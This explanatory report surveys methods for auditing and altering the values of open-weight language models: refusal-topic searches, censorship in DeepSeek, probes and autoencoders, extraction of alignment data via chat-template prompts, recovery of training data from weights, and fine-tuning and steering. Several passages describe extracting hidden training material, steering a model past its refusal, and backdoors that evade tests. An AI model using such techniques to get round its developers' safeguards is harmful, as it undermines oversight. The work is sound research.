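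Test results also depend on the kind of task. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% when the prompts were reworded, while decisions about concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%. This is a good reason to test a model on the tasks people will use it for. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) takes a similar approach with politicians' social media posts, asking the model for its stance on each post in five direct ways and also having it write a reply or a comment. The library could ask its assistant to summarise a news story about asylum seekers or help with a school essay. A few thousand such requests should give a usable answer on a subject somebody has already thought of, like immigration, and the library wouldn't need the training data.

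### Searching for topics a model won't discuss

A questionnaire covers only the subjects on it. Rager and colleagues built a search that starts from a phrase as general as "a sensitive topic". They write the beginning of the model's reply so that the model continues with a list of topics it avoids. A program removes duplicates and generates six requests for help with each new topic. It counts the topic as refused if the model turns down at least half of them. This check is needed because a model can easily list topics that it discusses freely. Refused topics become the starting points for further rounds.

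To measure how much the search missed, the researchers needed a model whose intended refusals were already public. They chose Tulu-3-8B, which Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with its post-training data. The safety examples in that data cover 36 topics. According to the abstract, the search found 31 of them, but the correct figure appears to be 30. The category results add up to 30, the text lists six missed topics, and 30 out of 36 matches the reported recall of 0.83.

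Asking Tulu-3 what it refuses to discuss worked almost as well as the search. It took fewer prompts and found 28 topics, for a recall of 0.77 according to Rager and colleagues. Both methods found every topic in the harm-related categories, such as fraud and hate speech. Only the search found that the model declines some subjective questions, which the library would probably want to know. Most of the topics that both methods missed involved harmless requests that treat the assistant as a person, such as asking it to describe a dream.

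The search was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B. DeepSeek made this model by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on material from R1, its own much larger model, and did not publish that material. Asking DeepSeek-R1-70B directly what it refuses to discuss did not reveal its political censorship, but the search found refusals in all 11 categories that Rager and colleagues class as sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, protests, human rights and COVID-19. The original Llama model did not show this pattern.

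Nobody can say what share of DeepSeek's forbidden topics the search found, because there is no public list to check it against. The 0.83 figure from Tulu-3 doesn't apply to a model trained so differently. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell without access to the training data whether a developer intended a refusal or the model generalised it from something else.

Naseh and colleagues studied the full 671-billion-parameter R1. They gathered questions from Reddit and Twitter about subjects censored in China, and had another model write more. They removed questions that any of three comparison models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. Only 2.7% of R1's responses to these were outright refusals, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. The other 97.3% were scripted statements favourable to China, such as a declaration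 that Taiwan has belonged to it since ancient times.

The censorship also depended on the language and the task. R1 censored 99.6% of the questions when they were asked in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. When Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects, they saw no censorship. A library that checked R1 only by having it summarise the news would have missed the problem.

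The two studies got different results for the one model they both tested. DeepSeek-R1-70B censored only about 15 of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions (0.15%), even though the search had found it refusing whole categories of Chinese politics. Language may be part of the explanation. Many of the topics in the search came out in Chinese, and the program then requested test questions in Chinese, whereas Naseh and colleagues tested the smaller DeepSeek models only in English. Neither study checked whether this accounts for the difference. Anyone who downloads the model can check by asking it the same questions in both languages, and being able to settle disputes between auditors this way is one of the best things about having the weights.

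### Looking for values in the activations

So far the weights have mainly made it easier to ask the model questions. They also let researchers look inside the model for a concept such as "Republican" or "loyal to the Chinese government". At each layer, the model represents the text it is processing as lists of numbers, and researchers look for patterns in these lists that match the concept.

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives its form as Wh + b, where h is the list of activations and the probe learns W and b from labelled examples. To choose between two labels, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and picks one label if the total is high and the other if it is low.

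Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to train probes on Llama 3.1 8B. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. A probe on the eighteenth of its 32 layers reached an AUC of 0.935 in cross-validation, meaning that, given one tweet from each party, it would rank them correctly about 93.5% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, but the activations seem to hold more information about party than the model's answers do.

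However, this probe identifies the politics of whoever wrote the text. A model can recognise a Republican speech without leaning Republican, just as a political scientist can. As Tam notes, Kim, Evans and Schein had already found political perspective in the activations of language models in 2025, so it is fairly well established that models represent people's politics. Showing that a model has a political lean of its own requires further evidence.

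Tam steered the model, which means changing its activations while it writes. Pushing them one way along the direction the probe had found made the model continue "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system, while pushing them the other way produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". The direction therefore affects what the model writes. If it also captured the model's whole lean, removing it should have left neutral text. It did for some prompts, but other completions kept a conservative or left-leaning slant. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread through the weights, that one direction may not capture all of it, or that later layers may restore it.

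A probe can find only a concept that somebody has labelled. Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without labels. An autoencoder is a second network that translates the activations h into a much longer list z, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) writes the two steps as:

z = f(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

The W and b terms are learned numbers, and f and g are simple functions. Training makes the rebuilt version ĥ as close to h as possible while allowing only a few entries of z to be active at once. This limit tends to give each entry, or feature, a narrower meaning. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

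Tam trained autoencoders with 32,768 features, of which at most 64 could be active at a time. Of the ten features that mattered most for identifying a party, five had a recognisable political theme. One responded to attacks on the government over issues such as tax collection and immigration enforcement, and all 30 of the tweets that activated it most came from Republicans. Another of the ten responded to angry language from both parties, so it gave little information about either.

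Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) report the most relevant result for values in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They trained a kind of autoencoder on two models at once, with some features reserved for each model and the rest shared. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party exclusive to Qwen and one for American exceptionalism exclusive to Llama. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something like propaganda when they turned the Communist Party feature up and a more truthful answer when they turned it down. Across 30 prompts, steering each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other.

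This is better evidence about a value than Tam's probe, because it connects a feature inside the model to the model's default behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken still had to do a lot of sorting, and they report that most of the features exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The Communist Party feature turned up in all five of their training runs, but the American one in only four, and some narrower features about China in two or three. They make no claim about whether these features came from deliberate training or from the data in general.

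Suppose the library used these methods and found a feature that responds to text about immigrants lowering wages. The library would then know that its assistant represents this argument, but the feature should also be active whenever the assistant describes the debate fairly or translates a campaign leaflet. If turning the feature up made the answers more hostile to immigration, the library would know that the feature can influence them. To find out whether it does so in normal use, the library would need to turn the feature down and see whether the assistant's answers to ordinary questions changed. It would measure that change with a stance score, so it would still need to write good questions.

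These studies also didn't test their methods on anything close to the best open-weight models. The political results all come from models with about 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is hundreds of times larger. Tam ran everything on one high-end chip, but storing the activations took 6.6 terabytes, and developing the method took more than 1,000 hours of computing. A university could afford that for a small model. Tam warns that larger models may spread the same concept over several layers or represent it differently.

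### Whether auditors find only what they look for

Much of this evidence comes from people who already suspected something. Naseh and colleagues began with subjects that China censors, and Tam began with tweets labelled by party. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political features because of what Rager and colleagues had reported about DeepSeek. People who don't suspect that an assistant treats tenants unfairly may never ask it about tenants.

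In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to search for prompts that bring out a particular behaviour in another model. This could save an auditor a great deal of work, but somebody still has to specify which behaviour to look for.

Auditors can find things they did not expect, contrary to the strongest reading of the objection. The search of DeepSeek-R1-70B reached Chinese politics even though nobody had supplied a list of political topics. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, which they had not known to look for.

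But both methods can miss important facts about a model's values. A search for refusals can't reveal that an assistant answers every question about immigration by starting with wages. A comparison of two models shows how they differ, so it would probably miss a prejudice that both had learned from similar web pages. And a model with a backdoor could pass every test that didn't include the trigger.

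Open weights help by letting many people examine the model. A refugee charity and a landlords' association would think of different questions, and each could test the same fixed model without the developer's permission. A bias is then less likely to go unnoticed, although nobody can work out how much less likely without knowing which biases the model has.

Anyone can find out which requests Tulu-3's developers intended it to refuse by reading the examples in its safety data. An auditor without that data would probably never guess that the developers had trained it to turn down requests to describe a dream.

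## Can the missing training data be recovered from the weights?

Ai2 published the examples that taught Tulu-3 to refuse requests to describe a dream, but most developers of open-weight models don't publish such examples. If users could recover them from the weights, they would lose much less when a developer withheld them. The library could download a model, recover the answers it was trained on, and look for the ones about immigration.

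This isn't a far-fetched idea. Every training example changes the weights slightly, and models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word.

### Getting a model to repeat its training examples

During post-training, developers wrap each conversation in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Because base models don't normally see these markers, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that a model would associate them with its post-training examples. They gave the model only the markers that open a user's turn, and it wrote both a question and an answer. Users of a closed model can't normally do this, because the service adds the markers.

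Barbero and colleagues tested the method on Ai2's OLMo 2 13B because Ai2 publishes the training data, which let them check the output. Ai2 had used about 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers generated one million pieces of text and searched for the closest real example to each.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. A common measure of similarity is based on how many character changes it takes to turn one text into the other, and texts usually have to score at least 0.9 to count as a match. The model repeated almost nothing by this standard. But in one case it wrote a maths problem that scored only 0.70 against a training example, even though the question and correct answer were the same and only the wrong options and some of the surrounding wording had changed.

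Barbero and colleagues therefore used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The maths problem scored 0.99 for similarity. They chose a threshold of 0.95 after reading pairs with various scores. They concluded that matching characters undercounts the extractable data at least tenfold.

They present the extraction rate as a distribution of scores and don't give an overall percentage above the threshold. In a smaller comparison of 1,000 generations, the average similarity to the closest training example was 0.892 with the opening markers and 0.857 with only the marker that begins any text. One of the pairs they print, with a score of 0.90, is two different problems about renting a car for $40 a day. The typical output therefore seems to share a subject and format with some training example, and only the higher-scoring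 ones are near copies. A user without the original data can't easily tell which outputs are near copies.

The model was also more likely to repeat an example closely if the earlier training data contained similar text, or if the fine-tuning data included many versions of the same problem. Most of the recovered examples that Barbero and colleagues show are maths problems and puzzles. A few hundred political answers from one contractor might have no near-duplicates anywhere, so the method could easily miss them.

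To test whether the recovered text was useful, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 7B base model on about 930,000 filtered generations and compared it with the same base model fine-tuned on Ai2's real examples. The two models scored within five percentage points of each other on seven of eight benchmarks, and the one trained on recovered text did better on three. On the eighth, a test of following instructions, it scored 50% and the other model scored 66%. The benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so these results don't show whether the two models would take the same stances on immigration.

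Barbero and colleagues also recovered questions used in reinforcement learning, which is more surprising. The developers of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a maths model, rewarded it for correct answers and never directly trained it to write the questions, but it still reproduced some of them word for word. In a further test, a base model trained on 57,000 problems extracted from a similar model did about as well on four maths benchmarks as one trained on the real problems.

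Supervised fine-tuning usually corrects only the answers too, so it is odd that models learn the questions at all. Barbero and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. If Q is the question and A the answer, a small training step that makes A more probable will also make Q more probable when

∇log P(A | Q) · ∇log P(Q) > 0

Each ∇ term is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. A positive product means the two directions partly agree, so training the model on the answer also makes it more likely to produce the question.

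These tests left out the 378,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used in the next stage of OLMo 2's training. This omission matters for studying values because each pair shows which answer the developer rejected as well as which one it preferred. A model might repeat the preferred answer, but preference optimisation makes it less likely to produce the rejected one.

Rare examples may be easier to reach with a more active search. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) also starts from nearly empty prompts, but then slightly alters the model's outputs and uses them as new prompts to reach less common parts of the fine-tuning data.

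The clearest recovery of material about values involved a proprietary model. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to write out a long document that described its core values and was not in its standing instructions. Models often invent such documents, but when Weiss regenerated one response ten times, the only change was "a dropped parenthetical", according to the account quoted by Willison (2025). Other passages varied more. Weiss doubted that any sections were missing, because 20 short continuations past the apparent ending differed from one another.

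Weiss's repetitions were good evidence that the model was reciting something, but it took someone at Anthropic to settle what it was. Futurism's *Funk Soul AI Models* reported that Anthropic's Amanda Askell then confirmed the text was "based on a real document" used in training. Anthropic published its full constitution for Claude in January 2026, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). This case can't show how often the same method would work on open-weight models, though their users have at least as much freedom over the prompt.

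### Finding public text with the same effect

Instead of asking a model to write out its data, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, worked backwards from the change in the weights. Their method, SELECT, needs the base weights, θ₀, and the final weights, θ_f. Subtracting one from the other shows how far fine-tuning moved each weight. Training the base model on any given document would also push the weights in some direction, called the document's gradient. SELECT searches a large public collection for a set of documents, B, whose combined push points from the base weights towards the final ones. It tries to make this sum as large as possible:

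Σ ∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀), adding over every document x in B

Here ∇ℓ(x; θ₀) is the push from document x, signed to point in the direction training would move the weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results.

If a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning raised the first by 3 and the second by 1, a document that pushes them by (2, 0) scores 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6. One that pushes them by (0, 2) scores 2, and one that pushes them by (−1, 0) scores −3. The first document best matches what fine-tuning did.

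Taking the highest-scoring documents produces many near-duplicates, so SELECT adds documents one at a time, taking into account those already chosen. It also repeats the calculation at points between the base and final weights, because a document's effect on the weights changes during training.

In the main test, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to sort news stories from the AG News dataset into four topics. SELECT then chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the fine-tuned model labelled them. A new model sorted 65.6% of stories correctly when trained on randomly chosen passages, 80.1% when trained on SELECT's choices, and 88.3% when trained on the real data. SELECT therefore closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between random passages and real data. It closed only about two-fifths of the gap for sorting encyclopedia entries and a third for classifying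 film reviews.

The researchers also fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on ordinary text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Training on random text gave a perplexity of 3.3, compared with 2.3 for selected text and 2.0 for the real data. On a smaller Llama model, a much simpler rule that chose documents by how predictable they were did almost as well as SELECT, with a perplexity of 2.63 against 2.61.

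These are good results for someone who wants to train a similar model, but we can learn little from them about the original data. Morris and colleagues measured the distance between the real fine-tuning data and the text each method chose, again using embeddings. For the larger Llama model, the distance was 1.331 for random text and 1.329 for selected text. In a separate check that the measure responds to the right data, they gradually replaced recovered documents with real ones, and the distance fell to 0.685.

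Morris and colleagues think the distances barely differed because the public collection already resembled the real data. If so, the resemblance came from their choice of collection, and SELECT added almost nothing to it. The selected text made the new model much more like the original but revealed little more about the original's training data.

This is possible because very different documents can change the weights in similar ways. Suppose a contractor's answers taught the library's assistant to begin every discussion of immigration with wages. SELECT might find newspaper columns that have the same effect, and the library could use them to train a similar assistant. But the library still wouldn't know that the contractor existed or that the same person had written the examples on policing, and it might wrongly conclude that the habit came from the newspaper.

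A working substitute reveals more about the real data when the developer used public examples. Morris and colleagues mixed some of the real fine-tuning data into the public collection, and the more they included, the more closely the selection resembled the real data. A developer who quietly reused a public dataset might therefore leave enough evidence in the weights for somebody to identify it.

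SELECT needs the weights from before the training as well as the final weights. Users of Kimi K3.1 Pro have the weights of Kimi K3, so in principle they could study the training between the two. However, the largest model in these experiments was about a thousandth the size of the Kimi models.

### Estimating what the data was about

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) follows up on SELECT by trying to recover only a summary of the fine-tuning data, namely the share that belonged to each of several categories. The method takes sample texts from each category and measures how strongly they push the base weights towards the final ones. The best version had an average error per category of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2 small, two small models from 2018 and 2019. Guessing equal shares gave an error of 15.4 points.

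In principle, the library could use categories such as "favours fewer immigrants" and "favours more". One of the tests was a little like this, using reviews sorted from negative to positive. The error was 2.2 points for BERT but 12.9 for GPT-2, only slightly better than the 14.9 from guessing equal shares. WARP also requires samples from the same source as the real data, which an outsider may not have. Huang and colleagues leave open whether WARP would work on modern models, which go through several stages of training.

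An investigator who doesn't know the categories can use a method from Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*. They give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same ordinary web text and compare the scores that each assigns to every possible next token. For a token v after the text x, the difference is

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_FT(x) − ℓᵛ_B(x)

where FT is the fine-tuned model and B the base model. They then list the tokens that most often have the largest increases. After fine-tuning on documents about baking, for example, a model may give "cake" a higher score even in the middle of an unrelated passage.

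Kocher and colleagues tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of those beliefs. One token was "chocolate", which matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The word is a very useful lead for an investigator, but it doesn't show what the model believes about chocolate. If "refugees" appeared on the library's list, the staff would know to ask about refugees, but they would still have to work out the model's slant from its answers.

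Artificial examples like these may be easier to detect than ordinary post-training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a single subject was still detectable when researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the original base model, even though the difference between them also included all of the normal post-training. But Kocher and colleagues point out that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data makes the subject harder to detect. Their method held up better than an earlier one when they mixed in up to two parts of unrelated text for each part of fine-tuning data.

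Pretraining data is harder to study this way because there is no earlier trained model to compare with. One approach is to infer the mixture of training data from what the model writes, and *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) traces this approach through earlier work. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) have a model generate text from neutral prompts and use a classifier to sort it into categories. They know from labelled documents how often the classifier confuses each category with the others, so they can correct for its mistakes. If p lists the share of text that the classifier assigns to each category and C is its table of confusion rates, they estimate the true shares π by making Cᵀπ as close as possible to p.

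They score an estimate by how much it overlaps with the mixture that the developer reported. With six broad categories, the overlap was 94% to 95% for three models and 79% for a fourth. It fell to between 62% and 66% with 17 categories, and to 30% for a model trained on 87 programming languages. The high scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the data comes from one category. Luo and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 after fixing all the details of their method on earlier models:

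| Category | Real share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| Code from GitHub | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.3% |
| Books | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The overlap here is 86%, although the estimates for books and Wikipedia are far off. Guessing that all of the data came from the web would have scored 77%. For OLMo 2, whose data was 95.5% web text, the same guess would have scored 95.5%, compared with the method's 89%.

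Even a perfect estimate of these shares wouldn't help the library much, since most of what people write about immigration could fall under "web". More specific categories can be informative. When Luo and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of a small model's training data with toxic text, they estimated the toxic share at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. But their method only estimates shares for categories listed in advance, and they warn that extensive post-training may distort the results. A user would do best to apply it to a base model, if the developer has released one.

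None of these methods reconstructs a pretraining corpus, and reconstructing a large one is almost certainly impossible. At two bytes per parameter, OLMo 2 13B takes up about 26 gigabytes. Its pretraining data takes up 22.4 terabytes, more than 800 times as much, so the weights can't hold more than a small part of it word for word. Fine-tuning data is much more realistic to recover because it often takes up less than a gigabyte, according to Morris and colleagues. That helps people studying values, who have particular reason to want the post-training examples. But they can't expect to recover documents that the developer filtered out before training. Nor can they expect to recover the instructions given to human raters about which answers to prefer, unless the developer also trained the model on those instructions, as Anthropic did with its document about Claude's values.

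## Can users change a model's values with the weights alone?

The library can write new answers to train its assistant on, even though it can't recover the ones a contractor wrote. Anyone with a model's weights can train the model further on new examples, or alter its activations while it runs, without the developer's data. The evidence so far suggests that these methods can change a model's stances and manner a great deal, though some values are much easier to change than others.

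### Fine-tuning on new answers

For supervised fine-tuning, the library would collect questions about immigration and write the answer it wants to each one. Training then adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable, which means lowering this loss:

L_SFT = −E[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here x is a question, y is the library's answer, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that answer. E is the average over all examples. The next word of a balanced answer adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, but 0.7 if the model gives it a probability of 0.5. The formula doesn't use the developer's data, so the library needs only the weights and its own examples.

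Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA leaves each of the model's original tables of weights, W₀, as it was and learns a correction from two much smaller tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + sBA

The s is a fixed scaling number. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, full fine-tuning adjusts d × k numbers. LoRA adjusts only r(d + k), where r is a small number the user chooses (*Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, 2026). For a 4,096 by 4,096 table with r = 64, LoRA adjusts about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The library could keep this correction, called an adapter, in a separate file and remove it if the results were bad.

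The smaller size doesn't seem to hurt results much. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes research on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model in which reinforcement learning from human feedback worked as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, or slightly better.

### How far fine-tuning moves a stance

The most direct evidence comes from *Value Drifts*, in which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances throughout post-training. They started with four base models, two from Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). Their test questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. They removed purely factual questions and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

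Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. On immigration, for example, a model might score 0.5 for support, 0.4 for neutral and 0.1 for opposition. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

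The researchers fine-tuned the models on two public datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca consists of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised its neutral score on immigration by 0.38, and the score was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its neutral score by only 0.01 and its support for immigration by 0.15.

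Bhatia and colleagues classed 72.3% of the WildChat examples related to their immigration test questions as neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca as supportive, though neither dataset's makers set out to teach a view on immigration. The models picked up the mix of stances in their examples. The library can therefore influence its assistant's values by choosing its own mix, but it could also shift the assistant's politics by accident while training it to write better emails.

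A neutral score can also hide a difference that matters to the library, because refusals and balanced discussions both count as neutral. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. The chatbot in those conversations was GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. If the library wanted an assistant that explains both sides of the immigration debate, it would do better to write such explanations for fine-tuning than to use WildChat.

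The change in stance didn't seem to cost the models much ability. Bhatia and colleagues saw no decline on four standard benchmarks.

Fine-tuning may be just as important in much larger models. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers gave supervised fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning, to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. These models scored much like the finished products on a range of safety tests. The researchers limit their claim to Gemini, and they tested behaviors such as refusals and cheating on programming tasks, not political stances.

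### Training on pairs of answers

Preference optimisation lets the library show the model what to avoid as well as what to do. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), it would need two answers to each question, a preferred one, y_w, and a rejected one, y_l. It would also keep an untouched copy of the model it downloaded, known as the reference model. The loss is

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))]

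Each fraction measures how much an answer's probability has changed since training began. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more than the rejected one. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the reference. At the start both fractions are 1, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, a β of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.63.

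Bhatia and colleagues used two popular public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, to apply preference optimisation to models they had already fine-tuned. The models' stances mostly stayed close to where fine-tuning had left them. For example, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on UltraFeedback raised support for immigration by 0.02 and opposition by 0.10. The researchers call the changes minimal, which is a little too strong, because SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

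This is probably because the two answers in these datasets usually take about the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Suppose both answers about immigration are neutral but the preferred one is better organised. Training on this pair makes the model more likely to organise its answers well, but barely changes how neutral they are, because the preferred and rejected answers are both neutral.

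To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one set of models to prefer the supportive answers and another set to prefer the opposing ones. They compared DPO and SimPO with PPO, the classic kind of reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. These are the changes on immigration for Llama-3-3B, which they had already fine-tuned on WildChat:

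| Method | Preferred answers | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Supportive | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| PPO | Opposing | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| DPO | Supportive | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| DPO | Opposing | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | Supportive | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| SimPO | Opposing | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

When the gap between the two answers was wide enough, DPO changed the model's stance more than the original fine-tuning had. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the reference model, and found that weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. They think SimPO changed the model less than DPO did because it mostly stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. But they also set DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, 20 times higher than that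 of the other two methods, and this may account for some of DPO's larger effect.

They conclude that DPO more easily strengthens a stance the model already leans towards than reverses it. Qwen3-4B fits this pattern on immigration, where its support rose by 0.56 after training on supportive answers but its opposition rose by only 0.16 after training on opposing ones. Llama-3-3B was more flexible on abortion, where the same two kinds of training raised support by 0.84 and opposition by 0.90. But on racism, training Llama-3-3B to prefer supportive answers slightly lowered its support. A user can't assume that a training method that worked on one topic will work on another.

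A general-purpose preference dataset probably won't correct the model's lean. The library needs pairs of answers, one slanted and one balanced, and the two should be about equally long and well written. Otherwise the model may learn the difference in style instead.

### Steering with persona vectors

Steering, which Tam used on the sentence about Medicare, changes the activations instead of the weights:

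h → h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is a direction that represents some trait, and α sets how strongly to push h in that direction. Tam found v by training a probe on labelled tweets. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which require only a written description of the trait.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used the same method on a much larger set of traits. To find the direction for sycophancy, for instance, they would instruct the model to answer a set of questions sycophantically, then instruct it to answer without flattery. They average the activations over each group of answers and subtract:

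v = (average h when the answers show the trait) − (average h when they don't)

If a layer had only two activations, and they averaged (3, 1) in the sycophantic answers and (1, 1) in the others, v would be (2, 0). Setting α to 0.5 would then add (1, 0) to the activations at every step. A negative α suppresses the trait, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests using it to correct unwanted traits a model picked up during fine-tuning.

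Chen and colleagues demonstrated this by steering models on traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the more strongly Chen and colleagues steered a model, the worse it did on tests of general ability such as MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions.

Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits on Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed each trait, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering at full strength raised the scores for 19 general personality traits by an average of 21 points in Qwen and 11 in gpt-oss. For nine traits that matter when a model carries out tasks, such as being resourceful or ethical, the average increases were only 4 and 2 points. Scores changed the most for exaggerated or undesirable styles, including hyperbole in both models, impoliteness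 in Qwen and sycophancy in gpt-oss.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering doesn't give uniform control over behaviour. Their results support this, but part of the pattern comes from the scale, because both models already scored at least 70 for being ethical without steering and had limited room to rise. They did not systematically test how far a negative α could lower the score, which matters to someone who dislikes a model's default. They also used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, so it scored its own answers.

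Steering towards two traits at once was unreliable. Zeng and colleagues tried 171 pairs of traits in Qwen, and both traits showed clearly in only 64. In 67 pairs one trait crowded out the other, and in 40 both became much weaker. If the library wanted its assistant to be both warmer and less inclined to agree with worried parents, it would have to test the two changes together as well as separately.

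Subtracting averages may also be a poor way to choose the direction. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared several methods on the persona-vector traits. At a coherence score of 80, subtracting averages scored 49.8 for trait expression in Llama-3.1-8B, while a method trained to mimic the effect of a prompt scored 99.1. When the steered text had to be as coherent as text from a prompted model, the scores fell to 30.2 and 76.5. Much of the damage that people associate with steering may therefore come from subtracting averages, the simplest version of it.

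### Changing a finished assistant

Bhatia and colleagues did all the post-training of their models themselves, so their results don't show how easily someone else can change a company's finished assistant. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tried to change one, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They wanted the model's advice to reflect the priorities of the person asking. They used the survey answers of 152 Americans and 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as concern for others, achievement and power. For each value, they made a steering vector and trained a LoRA adapter with DPO. They also tried naming the person's most relevant values in the prompt, along with any relevant ones the person cared little about. The match in the table below is a rank correlation, which would be 1 if the advice put the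 values in the same order as the person did. A judge model scored the logic of the advice from 1 to 5.

| Method | Match with the person's values | Logical quality |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| LoRA with DPO | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Steering and prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| LoRA with DPO, and prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

The prompt alone did about as well as fine-tuning or steering alone, and anyone using a model through an API can write a prompt. Having the weights made a clear difference only when Poole and Jahanbakhsh combined the methods.

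People saw a smaller drop in logic than the judge model did, giving the combination of LoRA and prompt 3.88, compared with 4.10 for the unchanged model. But they also saw a smaller gain in the targeted values. On a six-point scale for how strongly answers expressed those values, they rated the prompted answers an average of only 0.19 points higher than the unchanged model's. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not ask people to rate the values in the steered or fine-tuned answers.

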